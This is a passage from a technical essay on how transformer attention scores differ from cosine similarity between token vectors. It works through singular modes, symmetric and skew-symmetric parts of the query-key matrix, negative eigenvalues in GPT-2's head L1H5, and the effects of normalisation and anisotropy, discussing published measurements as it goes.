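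Kuang and colleagues found a similar threshold when they trained six-layer transformers to predict a linear function's value at a new point from examples of the function. Across a range of model sizes, the transformers failed until the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. Both results concern inputs that vary substantially along every dimension. If a model's layer inputs vary mostly along a few directions, a small head can still read most of what distinguishes them.

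### Modes: pairs of directions with a strength

The singular value decomposition of $M$ lists what a head reads and how much each part counts. Imagine trying out every possible query input and key input of length 1. Some pair, $u_1$ and $v_1$, gives the largest value of $u^T M v$, and that value is the strength $\sigma_1$. Now search again, allowing only query inputs at right angles to $u_1$ and key inputs at right angles to $v_1$. The best pair is $u_2$ and $v_2$, with strength $\sigma_2$. After at most $d_{\text{head}}$ rounds only zeros remain, and

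$$M = \sum_{n=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_n \, u_n v_n^T, \qquad x^T M y = \sum_{n=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} (u_n^T x)\, \sigma_n \,(v_n^T y).$$

Each term is a singular mode. Its contribution is the product of $\sigma_n$, the component of the query token's input along $u_n$, and the component of the key token's input along $v_n$. The sum of these contributions over all modes is the score before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

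The ordinary dot product has the same form, but it uses all $d$ directions, gives each a strength of 1, and measures both inputs along the same direction every time. A head can differ from it in each of these ways. The four-dimensional head above has a single mode, whose two directions are identical, and it fails to match the cosine only because it ignores the other three coordinates.

Even a head that reads every direction can rank keys differently from cosine similarity if it weights some directions more than others. Suppose a two-dimensional head has $M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ and the query token is at $(0.6, 0.8)$. A key token at $(0, 1)$ has a cosine of 0.8 with the query token and an undivided score of 0.8. A key token at $(0.6, -0.8)$ has a cosine of only −0.28 but an undivided score of 2.96, because it matches the query token along the direction that the head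 weights ten times as much.

Pan and colleagues give a reason to prefer modes to the individual coordinates of queries and keys. Replacing $W_Q$ by $A^T W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-1} W_K$, for any invertible matrix $A$, changes every query and key but not the scores, $M$ or its modes. However, the modes depend on how one writes the layer input. Researchers often fold the learned gains of the normalisation step into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which preserves the scores but changes $M$ and its modes.

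### Similar and dissimilar tokens in vision transformers

Pan and colleagues found the shift from similar to dissimilar tokens by studying 16 models from six families. The families are the original ViT; DeiT, which learns partly from a teacher model; CLIP, which is trained together with a text encoder; and DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA, which learn from images without labels.

They first measured attention on the Odd-One-Out dataset, whose 2,001 images each contain a group of similar objects (the distractors) and one object that differs from them (the target). In every image they chose one token on the target and one on a distractor, and measured what share of each token's attention went to its own category, the other category and the background. In most models, a token's own category received the largest share in the early layers, and the share of the other category or the background grew with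 depth. In the pretrained SimMIM model, which learns by filling in masked pixels, tokens instead attended more to their own category in later layers. That pattern disappeared after fine-tuning on classification.

These shares are not adjusted for area. If the background fills most of an image, a head that spreads its attention evenly will give most of it to the background, so part of the rise in late layers may come from attention becoming more diffuse. The experiment also groups tokens by object rather than by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

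The analysis of the weights addresses vectors directly. For each mode, Pan and colleagues computed the cosine between the query direction $u_n$ and the key direction $v_n$. On their reading, a cosine of 1 means that tokens attend to tokens like themselves, 0 that they attend to orthogonal tokens, and a negative value that they attend to opposite ones. They then averaged over modes, weighting each by its strength:

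$$\cos_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n \cos(u_n, v_n)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}.$$

This average was high in early layers and fell with depth, in some models reaching 0 in the middle layers. In the pretrained SimMIM, the DINO and DeiT models and the largest ViTs it rose again in the last few layers. (One summary point in the paper's introduction has these last layers turning to *dissimilar* tokens, but the analysis finds the opposite.)

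Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers reflect the training objective. Reconstructing masked patches may require consistency between tokens, while classification gathers evidence from different parts of a scene. SimMIM supports this, since its late rise vanished after fine-tuning for classification. I-JEPA fits less well because its encoder shows no late rise even though it is self-supervised. The proposed explanation is that the encoder behaves like a classifier, since simple classifiers trained on its outputs work well, and that the effect of self-supervision appears in I-JEPA's separate predictor module, where the cosines are high throughout. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known.

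They also considered anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to share a common direction. The centre tokens of unrelated ImageNet pictures had a positive average cosine in every model. Subtracting this from the average cosine for the modes left the downward trend but weakened the preference for similar tokens. However, the subtraction compares cosines between tokens with cosines between directions in the weights. Two unrelated directions in the weights have an expected cosine of 0 no matter how the model's tokens are distributed, so zero remains the right baseline for chance alignment in the weights. The corrected figure instead measures whether paired directions are more alike than two typical tokens.

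Images that strongly drive a mode provide examples of the dissimilar pairs. In one DINO head, fish or other objects in someone's hand attended to the person; in another, the lower part of a car attended to its upper part and wheels. Pan and colleagues also took the five images that most strongly drove each mode in ADE20K, a dataset with every object outlined, and checked whether the mode's two directions picked out the same object. The directions matched more often in early layers than in late ones, although the models varied a lot.

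### What the average measures

The strength-weighted average has a simpler form. Because $u_n$ and $v_n$ have length 1, the trace of $u_n v_n^T$ is their dot product, which is their cosine. Adding up the modes gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(M) = \sum_n \sigma_n \cos(u_n, v_n), \qquad \cos_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}.$$

So Pan and colleagues in effect measured the diagonal that Trockman and Kolter had plotted, on a scale from −1 to 1. For isotropic inputs, the average also has the same sign as the correlation between score and input dot product, but not the same size. In a head with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the correlation is at most 0.29 even when the average is 1. The four-dimensional head has an average of exactly 1, yet ranking its keys by input cosine put them in reverse order.

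An average of 0 is no easier to interpret. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ now be any two directions of length 1 at right angles, and let

$$M = u_1 u_2^T + u_2 u_1^T.$$

In this head, the token $u_1 + u_2$ scores 2 with itself, 0 with the orthogonal token $u_1 - u_2$, and −2 with its opposite, so for this query the head orders those three keys exactly as the input cosine does. By the reading above, the head would instead attend to orthogonal tokens, because both modes pair orthogonal directions, with cosine 0.

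The decomposition in this example is not unique, because the two strengths are equal. The same matrix has another valid decomposition in which one mode has cosine +1 and the other −1, which is already a problem for reading individual modes. The example also works when the strengths differ. With $M = u_1 u_2^T + 0.9\, u_2 u_1^T$, both cosines are 0 in every valid decomposition, but the token $x = u_1 + u_2$ scores 1.9 with itself, and its pattern vector, $M^T x$, has a cosine of 0.999 with the token.

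The reading fails because it considers only tokens that lie along a single query direction. Suppose that $u_1$ marks names and $u_2$ marks the subjects of sentences. In this head, names attend to subjects and subjects attend to names, so each mode joins two different properties. But a token that is both a name and a subject gives a high score to any other token that is both. By contrast, the token $u_1 - u_2$ has a score of −1.9 with itself. A trace of zero means that these positive and negative scores cancel when averaged over tokens spread evenly in all directions.

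Real tokens are not spread evenly. If $S$ is the average of $xx^T$ over a head's actual inputs, the average undivided score of a token with itself is $\operatorname{tr}(MS)$, which generally differs from $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ unless $S$ is the identity. In the example with strengths 1 and 0.9, this average score is 1.9 times the average product of a token's components along $u_1$ and $u_2$. It is positive if names tend to be subjects, even though $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is 0.

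The two claims in Pan and colleagues' study therefore differ in how well they are supported. The shift in attention from the same object to other objects and the background appears in real attention maps as well as in the modes. The stronger claim, that late layers prefer tokens with dissimilar vectors, rests mainly on the weights. Comparing scores with input cosines on the same images would test it directly.

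### Which modes matter on real data

Weighting modes by strength assumes that stronger modes have more influence on attention. A strong mode has none at all if every key in a text has the same value along $v_n$, because it then adds one constant to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels it. Sanyal and colleagues therefore rank modes by

$$I_n = \sigma_n \sqrt{\operatorname{var}(u_n^T x)\, \operatorname{var}(v_n^T y)},$$

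where the variances come from running the model on sample data. They keep the highest-ranked modes until these account for a chosen share of the total, delete the rest, and see how the model performs without any retraining.

In RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, keeping only the modes that make up 70% of the total in the last four layers left an average of 29 of 64 modes per head. The F1 score on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, a measure of answer accuracy out of 100, fell from 83.01 to 82.85. Applying the same rule to layers 4 to 7 (counting from zero) instead lowered F1 to 52.23. Many modes in the late layers therefore make almost no difference to this task, but the modes that the same rule removes from the middle layers do matter.

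Ranking by strength alone did much worse in layers 4 to 7 of RoBERTa-base on NewsQA, a second question-answering set. It kept about ten more modes per head and still scored 20.73, against 59.77 when the ranking also used the data. In ViT-B, a vision transformer, it lowered accuracy by only 0.74 percentage points (76.12 against 76.86). Strength may therefore be an acceptable weight for the models that Pan and colleagues studied but a poor one for applying their method to language.

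The formula also wrongly gives $I_n = 0$ when all queries have the same non-zero value along $u_n$ while keys differ along $v_n$. The mode then favours the same keys for every query, and the softmax does not cancel that effect.

Lee (2026), *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, separates weights from data in another way. (This is a single-author preprint by a different Lee from the one in Lee and colleagues.) For every head in five language models, Lee counted how many modes make up 90% of the sum of squared strengths in $M$. Then, for each of five 256-token book excerpts, Lee subtracted each query's average from the head's table of scores, decomposed the result, and counted how many components make up 90% of its variance. The medians over heads were as follows.

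| Model | Head dimension | Modes of $M$ needed | Components of the scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

The strengths, which Lee calls flat, are flatter than the scores, but perfectly equal strengths would need 58 of 64 modes, or 116 of 128. Each component in the last column is a pattern over the tokens of one text, not a mode of $M$, and can mix many modes. The small numbers in that column therefore mean that a head sorts the tokens of a given text along a few contrasts.

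Those small numbers warrant caution. The tables include scores between a token and later tokens, which the mask hides in use. A single unusual token, such as the first in the text, could also account for much of the variance. Small residuals still matter after the softmax. With ten components, the approximate attention weights differed from the true ones by the equivalent of moving roughly 15 to 23% of a query's attention to other tokens.

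Lee concludes that the important directions change with every text, so no fixed selection could capture them. The measurements show that the number of components is stable from text to text, but they do not compare the directions. Sanyal and colleagues' late layers are a partial counterexample, since a selection fixed in advance removed more than half the modes there with little harm. How far a head's relevant directions move between texts is still unknown, so an input cosine that tracks a head on one kind of text may not track it on another.

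### How few modes carry a single score

Franco and Crovella (2024) give the most detailed evidence on individual scores in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token, leaving out attention to the first token, they split each score into the contributions of the head's 64 modes.

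Usually 20 or fewer modes accounted for the score, and often only two or three did. The number depended on what the head does. L4H11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one mode. L8H6, which helps the model avoid repeating the name "John", used about six, and these were mostly the same across prompts. The duplicate-token head L3H0 used a broad set, as expected for a head that detects whether two tokens are identical. Of these heads, it is the best suited to a comparison over many directions. Scores also depended on few modes in 256 unrelated excerpts from The Pile, a large collection of text.

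Franco and Crovella count modes with a rule that tends to give small counts. It sets aside the largest group of contributions whose sum is zero or less and counts the rest. If four modes contribute 10, 4, 3 and −7, the last three cancel and only the first counts, although changing any of the other three would also change the score. They describe the rule as imperfect, but the contrast between heads doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The sparsity also isn't simply due to a few dominant strengths in $M$, since the modes in use are not just the strongest ones.

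A later paper, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), offers an explanation using a toy model whose tokens are sums of known directions, each standing for one property. The head had to attend whenever the query token had one particular property and the key token had another. It learned an $M$ with a single large strength, whose query direction matched the first property and whose key direction matched the second. Training also made these two directions orthogonal to each other and to all the others. A head can therefore do its job perfectly and still have a mode with cosine near 0, because its job is to link two different properties.

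Franco and Crovella also experimented on GPT-2 small by removing from a later head's input only what an earlier head had written along the modes the later head was using. The running vectors before and after the removal generally had a cosine above 0.999, and their lengths typically differed by less than 1%. Yet, with some exceptions, these removals weakened the model's preference for the correct name, and adding the same part a second time strengthened it.

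## Attention can be one-sided and can penalise sameness

A head that links one property in the query token to a different property in the key token will usually give a different score when the two tokens swap roles, whereas their cosine similarity is the same in either order. A vector's cosine similarity with itself is always 1, the maximum, while a head can score a token lower with itself than with a different but similar token. Both differences can occur even if the head uses every direction of its input.

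### Splitting the score in two

Suppose a head links pronouns to names. Its unscaled score is 6 when "she" forms the query and "Mary" the key, but only 2 the other way round. The average of the two scores is 4, and each lies 2 away from it. Every interaction matrix splits in the same way, into a symmetric and a skew-symmetric part:

$$M_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T), \qquad M_{\text{skew}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^T).$$

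For any two layer inputs,

$$x^T M_{\text{sym}}\, y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x^T M y + y^T M x\big), \qquad x^T M_{\text{skew}}\, y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x^T M y - y^T M x\big).$$

The symmetric part contributes 4 to both scores in the example. The skew-symmetric part contributes +2 when "she" is the query and −2 when "Mary" is.

If both tokens are the same, the two terms in the second formula cancel, so $x^T M_{\text{skew}}\, x = 0$ for every $x$. A token's score with itself therefore comes entirely from the symmetric part. *Balancing Fidelity and Diversity in Diffusion Models via Symmetric Attention Decomposition* (2026), which applies the split to image generators, describes this as the skew part contributing no quadratic energy.

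The skew part does affect how the head ranks other tokens. The head compares keys with the pattern vector $M^T x = M_{\text{sym}}\, x - M_{\text{skew}}\, x$, where $M_{\text{skew}}\, x$ is always orthogonal to $x$. For isotropic inputs, the skew part makes the scores vary more without making them agree better with the input dot product. It adds nothing to $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ in the numerator of the correlation derived earlier, but it increases $\lVert M \rVert_F$ in the denominator. If the two parts have equal Frobenius norms, the correlation is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ than for the symmetric part alone.

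*Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) states that, for all inputs, swapping the query and key inputs leaves the score unchanged exactly when the skew part of $M$ is zero, and flips its sign exactly when the symmetric part is zero. This applies to scores, not to attention weights. Even with a symmetric $M$, "she" may put most of its attention weight on "Mary" while "Mary" puts little on "she", because the softmax normalises each query's scores separately. In a model that predicts the next token, the mask also hides one of the two scores for every pair in a text, so a head's one-sidedness shows only when the same words appear in the opposite order elsewhere.

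### Where the balance comes from

Saponati and colleagues trace the balance between the two parts to the training objective. The score of query token $i$ with key token $j$ is $x_i^T M x_j$, and its derivative with respect to $M$ is the matrix $x_i x_j^T$. Each time token $j$ serves as context for predicting token $i$, training therefore adds a multiple of that matrix:

$$\Delta M \propto \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^T,$$

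where $\beta_{ij}$ reflects how much more attention from $i$ to $j$ would have helped the prediction.

Encoder-only models such as BERT learn to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. If tokens $i$ and $j$ are both hidden, the pair contributes $\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^T + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^T$. The two matrices are transposes of each other, so the sum is symmetric if the coefficients are equal. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 predict each token only from earlier ones, so a pair contributes just one of these terms, without the transposed term that could make the sum symmetric.

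The argument needs several assumptions. Saponati and colleagues assume that the two coefficients have the same sign and about the same size, which means that two tokens help predict each other about equally. BERT-style training hides only 15 to 30% of the tokens, so they estimate that about a quarter of the updates come from pairs of this kind. The true share could be higher, because the derivation leaves out the queries formed by visible tokens, which affect the prediction through later layers. Training also changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ rather than $M$ itself. This multiplies the terms by $W_Q^T W_Q$ or $W_K^T W_K$, and in general the sum stays symmetric only if these two products are alike.

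Saponati and colleagues also claim that next-token training gives $M$ a few columns with unusually large norms. Column $j$ of $M$ multiplies coordinate $j$ of the key token's input, so if column $j$ is dominant, that coordinate strongly influences the scores when it belongs to the key, but not necessarily when it belongs to the query. The proof is weak. In it, the columns grow more than the rows, but in any matrix the squared norms of the columns have the same sum as those of the rows, so the two can differ only in how unevenly that sum is distributed. The last step also relies on an inequality that makes the *row* norms more spread out, which would imply dominant rows. The evidence for dominant columns therefore comes from Saponati and colleagues' measurements of trained models.

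### Measurements in trained models

Their symmetry score is

$$s = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{sym}} \rVert_F^2 - \lVert M_{\text{skew}} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_F^2},$$

which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for a skew-symmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The published definition has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the stated range of −1 to 1. If the reported values include that factor, they are twice as large as they should be, but comparisons between models still hold.

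The directionality score compares the rows and columns whose norms are far above average. It is the total norm of these rows minus the total norm of these columns, divided by the sum of the two totals. A score of −1 means that only columns have norms this large. Both scores below are medians over a model's layers.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder-only | 0.51 | −0.08 |
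| RoBERTa-base | Encoder-only | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ALBERT-base | Encoder-only | 0.72 | −0.07 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder-only | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | Encoder-only | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder-only | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| GPT-J 6B | Decoder-only | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Decoder-only | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder-only | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | Decoder-only | 0.03 | −0.17 |

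A score of 0.51 means that the symmetric part accounts for about three quarters of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. Most encoder-only models score between 0.4 and 0.8, and most decoder-only models score below 0.2. The vision and audio models in the study show the same difference. ModernBERT is an exception, as it is encoder-only but scores lower than DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 that scores 0.19.

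The evidence on columns is less consistent. BERT-tiny has more dominant columns than any decoder-only model in the study, while LLaMA 3.1 405B is close to RoBERTa. The full list also has two entries for LLaMA 3 8B, at −0.65 and 0.01.

The decoder-only models closest to zero symmetry (LLaMA 3, the 70B version of LLaMA 2, Mistral, Mixtral and MobileLLM) all share each key matrix among several heads. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA 2 don't, and their symmetry scores are 0.12 and 0.17. Sharing keys may therefore account for some of the difference between encoder-only and decoder-only models. Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models as encoders and decoders with the same architecture, which gives better evidence for the effect of the training objective. On all three datasets, the encoders became more symmetric than the decoders, whose middle layers developed strong skew-symmetric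 parts.

These scores describe whole layers, because Saponati and colleagues measured the sum of the matrices of all the heads in a layer, which no individual head uses. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, measured 9,512 heads one at a time in 14 decoder-only models, including Mistral Small 24B, which also shares keys. The symmetric part of a random matrix accounts for barely more than half of the sum of squared entries on average. In each model, between 76% and 99% of the heads exceeded that average, and some heads were almost entirely symmetric. A layer score near zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the individual heads are one-sided.

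Saponati and colleagues also tested whether symmetry helps training by starting encoder-only models with $W_K = W_Q$. On Wikipedia text, a 4-layer model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 27% of the training time. A 12-layer model needed 80% of the time, and showed no gain on Jigsaw, a set of online comments. However, besides making $M$ symmetric, setting $W_K = W_Q$ prevents any token from having a negative score with itself and makes the score equal the input dot product on average over random matrices. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of symmetry from the effect of initially giving similar tokens higher scores.

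### Symmetric does not mean similar

A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors $p_n$, directions at right angles to each other that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. The eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ is the factor by which it does so. The contribution of the symmetric part to a score is then

$$x^T M_{\text{sym}}\, y = \sum_n \lambda_n\, (p_n^T x)(p_n^T y).$$

A symmetric query-key matrix has to use the same directions for both tokens, but its eigenvalues can be any real numbers, whereas in the ordinary dot product they are all 1. Two of the earlier example heads, the four-dimensional one and the one with weights of 10 and 1, had symmetric matrices and still ranked keys differently from the cosine.

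Eigenvalues can also be negative. $M = -I$ has a symmetry score of 1 even though it reverses the cosine's order for keys of equal length. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), which edits attention weights so that models describe images more accurately, interprets the symmetric part as mutual content similarity. The symmetric part is mutual by definition, but it measures similarity only if the eigenvalues are positive along the directions in which the inputs differ.

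Negative eigenvalues are what allow two tokens to score higher with each other than with themselves. For any $x$ and $y$,

$$(x - y)^T M (x - y) = x^T M x + y^T M y - x^T M y - y^T M x.$$

If "cat" scores higher with "dog" than with "cat", and "dog" scores higher with "cat" than with "dog", the right-hand side is negative. The left-hand side depends only on $M_{\text{sym}}$, and it can be negative only if $x - y$ has a component along an eigenvector of $M_{\text{sym}}$ with a negative eigenvalue. In a head without negative eigenvalues, every pair has at least one token that scores at least as high with itself as with the other.

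A preference in one direction doesn't require negative eigenvalues. In a head with $M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, both eigenvalues are positive, but the token $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 4.24 with itself and 6 with $(1, 0)$, even though both vectors have length 1.

### A head that matches "cat" with "dog" but not with "cat"

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 small behaves in this mutual way. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" to "blue", "green" and "yellow", and "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday". But "cat" doesn't attend to itself or to other occurrences of "cat" in the text. If the text contains no other word of the same category, the head attends to the marker at the beginning.

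This account comes from a short project for a training course. The project's author tested the head on shuffled lists of words from hand-picked categories and measured how much attention each word gave to *other* words in its category. L1H5 stood out from every other head in the model.

The head that avoids the current token must distinguish "cat" from "dog" by the words themselves rather than by their positions. The author tested this by replacing the output of each earlier component with its average. Replacing the position vectors or the output of the first attention layer made almost no difference to the attention pattern. Only the token embeddings and the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, affected it.

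Given this result, adding the feed-forward block's output to the token embedding approximates the head's layer input for any vocabulary entry, without running the model on a text. Multiplying $M$ by these vectors on both sides gave a score for every pair of tokens. The tokens that scored highest with "red" included "Green", "Blue", "Yellow" and "White", but not "red", "Red" or "RED". Likewise, "east" did not match "East" or "Eastern".

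The author then plotted the average score of pairs against their cosine, apparently computed from these approximate layer inputs. The score peaked at a cosine of about 0.95, not at 1. Most pairs had cosines between 0.6 and 0.9, so the curve near the peak is based on fewer pairs and the peak's exact position is uncertain. For this head, a high input cosine tends to indicate a related word, but the highest cosines belong to repetitions and spelling variants, which the head gives lower scores.

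When the author split $M$ into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts, the symmetric part alone reproduced both the matching within categories and the low scores of words with themselves. The skew-symmetric part had little effect on the pattern, even though its largest singular value was 1.35, against 1.86 for the symmetric part. It contributes nothing to a word's score with itself, so the low self-scores had to come from the symmetric part.

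### The same effect in two dimensions

Let the first coordinate of an input stand for "animal" and let the second distinguish one animal from another. The head uses the first coordinate in the ordinary way but reverses the sign of the second in the keys:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query token, "cat", is $x = (1, 0.16)$, and "dog" is $y = (1, -0.16)$. All the keys have the same length, up to rounding, and the scores are not divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

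| Key token | Input cosine with $x$ | Query-key score |
|---|---|---|
| $x = (1, 0.16)$ | 1 | 0.974 |
| $y = (1, -0.16)$ | 0.95 | 1.026 |
| $w = (0.90, 0.464)$ | 0.95 | 0.826 |
| $z = (0.16, 1)$ | 0.31 | 0 |

Agreement in the first coordinate adds 1 to the score of "cat" with either animal. The second coordinate subtracts $0.16^2 = 0.026$ from the score with "cat" and adds the same amount to the score with "dog". Of all keys of this length, $y$ has the highest score. The gap between the two scores is small, but if $M$ were a hundred times as large, still without the division, "dog" would get about 167 times the attention weight of "cat".

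The token $w$ has the same cosine with $x$ as $y$ does, but it scores lower than $x$ itself because it differs from $x$ in the opposite direction from $y$, with a larger second coordinate and a smaller first one. So a cosine of 0.95 doesn't determine whether a key will score above or below an exact copy of the query token. If tokens lay evenly on both sides of $x$, the average score in this example would peak at a cosine of 1. The peak at 0.95 in L1H5 therefore reflects how GPT-2's vocabulary is arranged as well as the head's matrix. Similar words must tend to differ in ways that raise the head's score.

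### What negative eigenvalues explain

The project attributes the avoidance to negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part, and reports that 33 of 64 eigenvalues are negative. This follows from the formula for a token's score with itself:

$$x^T M x = \sum_n \lambda_n\, (p_n^T x)^2.$$

The squares are never negative, so only a negative eigenvalue can lower the total.

To test the explanation, the author multiplied all the negative eigenvalues by a constant and recomputed the table of scores. As the constant went from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, the scores of words with themselves rose, while words of the same category continued to match. Self-scores can't go down, whatever the head does, because each negative term in the formula shrinks as the constant falls. At a constant of 0, no two words can score higher with each other than with themselves. The continued matching within categories is more informative,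 because it suggests that the positive eigenvalues carry what the words of a category have in common.

O'Desky corrects the count. The symmetric part of this head has 128 non-zero eigenvalues, 64 positive and 64 negative, and 33 is the number of negative ones among the 64 largest in absolute value. The same balance occurs in nearly every possible head whose head dimension is at most half the model's width. The reason is visible when the score of a token with itself is written as a difference of squares:

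$$x^T M x = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert (W_Q + W_K)\,x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert (W_Q - W_K)\,x \rVert^2.$$

With a head dimension of 64, the first term adds 64 squares and the second subtracts 64. If all 128 rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are linearly independent, this gives exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. If $W_Q = W_K$, the second term vanishes and there are no negative eigenvalues. O'Desky found equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in all 9,512 heads.

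Both L1H5 and heads that match a token to itself therefore have negative eigenvalues. The difference between them depends on how large those eigenvalues are and how far the inputs extend along their eigenvectors. O'Desky compared the sizes by sorting each head's positive and negative eigenvalues separately and checking which list was larger. The table gives the percentage of heads in each group.

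| Model | Positive side larger | Nearly balanced | Negative side larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36.8 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| OPT-13B | 75.7 | 6.0 | 18.3 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2 | 55.2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.8 | 53.8 | 9.5 |
| All 14 models | 57.4 | 28.5 | 14.1 |

For isotropic inputs, a token's average score with itself is the sum of all the eigenvalues. This sum will usually be negative in the 42 heads of GPT-2 small whose negative side is larger, which fits the negative diagonals that Trockman and Kolter saw in GPT-2. Such heads are less common in most of the other models. However, real inputs are not isotropic, so the table can't show how many heads avoid repeated words.

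The evidence for that behaviour comes from one short project on a single head, L1H5, of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The author chose the word categories by hand and did not compare the head's eigenvalues with those of other heads. The author also changed the eigenvalues only in a table of scores computed outside the model, so the effect on GPT-2's predictions is unknown. Counting how often each head in current models gives its highest score to a similar token rather than an identical one would show whether heads like L1H5 are rare or common.

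## Vector length, shared directions and attention sinks

A head can pass over the token with the highest cosine similarity even when $M$ has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose $M$ is the identity, the query input has length 1, and we leave out the scaling constant. A key input of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. A key input of length 2 with a cosine of 0.6 scores higher, at 1.2, because it is longer.

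### What normalisation removes and what it leaves

Most transformers even out the lengths before each attention layer. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales every running vector $h$ to the same length,

$$h \;\mapsto\; \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The only differences in input length that remain are those the gains create. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, fold the gains into the next weight matrix, which makes the input lengths exactly equal.

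Folding the gains in changes the input cosine but not the scores. For example, the inputs $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ have a cosine of 0.28. Gains of 2 and 0.5 turn them into $(1.6, 0.3)$ and $(1.6, -0.3)$, which have a cosine of 0.93. A reported input cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know whether it was computed before or after the gains were applied.

Inputs of equal length can produce keys of different lengths. Suppose $W_K$ maps some input directions to zero and scales the rest equally. If one token has 4% of its input's squared length in the remaining directions and another has 1%, the first token's key is twice as long. If both keys are at the same acute angle to the query, the first token's score is also twice as high.

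Directions that a head ignores also have an indirect effect. Adding a vector along one of them to a layer input leaves the key unchanged, but adding it to the running vector before normalisation makes that vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the part that the head reads. If that part has length 1 and the rest grows from 3 to 6, the key loses almost half its length. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, call this interference. When they artificially perturbed vector lengths by up to about 10% in models trained to add numbers, a head's concentrated attention jumped to a different token in only about 1% of cases.

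Some recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys themselves. Apart from gains, the score becomes

$$s = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\frac{x^T M y}{\lVert W_Q x \rVert\, \lVert W_K y \rVert},$$

which is a constant times the cosine between query and key. Key length no longer matters, and with a head dimension of 128 the score stays between −11.3 and 11.3 unless the gains widen the range. But this cosine comes after the projections. Normalising queries and keys removes one reason for the input cosine to disagree with the head, and leaves the reasons that lie in $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

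### Why unrelated tokens can have a cosine of 0.9

The vectors $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of $9/10$ because they share the component $(3, 0, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is 0.

In a simple form of anisotropy, every vector is the sum of the same mean vector and a deviation at right angles to it. If the mean has length 3, each deviation has length 1, and two deviations have cosine $c$, then the full vectors have cosine $0.9 + 0.1c$. Their cosine therefore stays between 0.8 and 1, even though the deviations can be anything from opposite to identical.

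*Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, a 2023 exercise for interpretability trainees, shows the effect in token embeddings. The average cosine over pairs from 5,000 random vocabulary items is above 0.9 in GPT-Neo 125M and about 0.3 in GPT-2 small, a model of similar size. According to the published answer, GPT-Neo's embeddings have a very large mean, and a typical token embedding has a cosine of about 0.95 with it. Two embeddings that share only that mean would have a cosine of $0.95^2$, or 0.90, which is consistent with the measured average. The puzzle offers no firm explanation for the difference between the models, but suggests that the mean may help control the scale of the normalisation step.

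GPT-Neo also adds a position vector to each token embedding, and the author notes that the average position vector could have the same effect as the mean embedding. It could also cancel part of the mean embedding. A high average cosine among token embeddings therefore doesn't show that the first layer's inputs are as similar as the embeddings.

Anisotropy comes from the average vector over many tokens. LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, doesn't remove this average because it subtracts only the mean of each vector's own coordinates.

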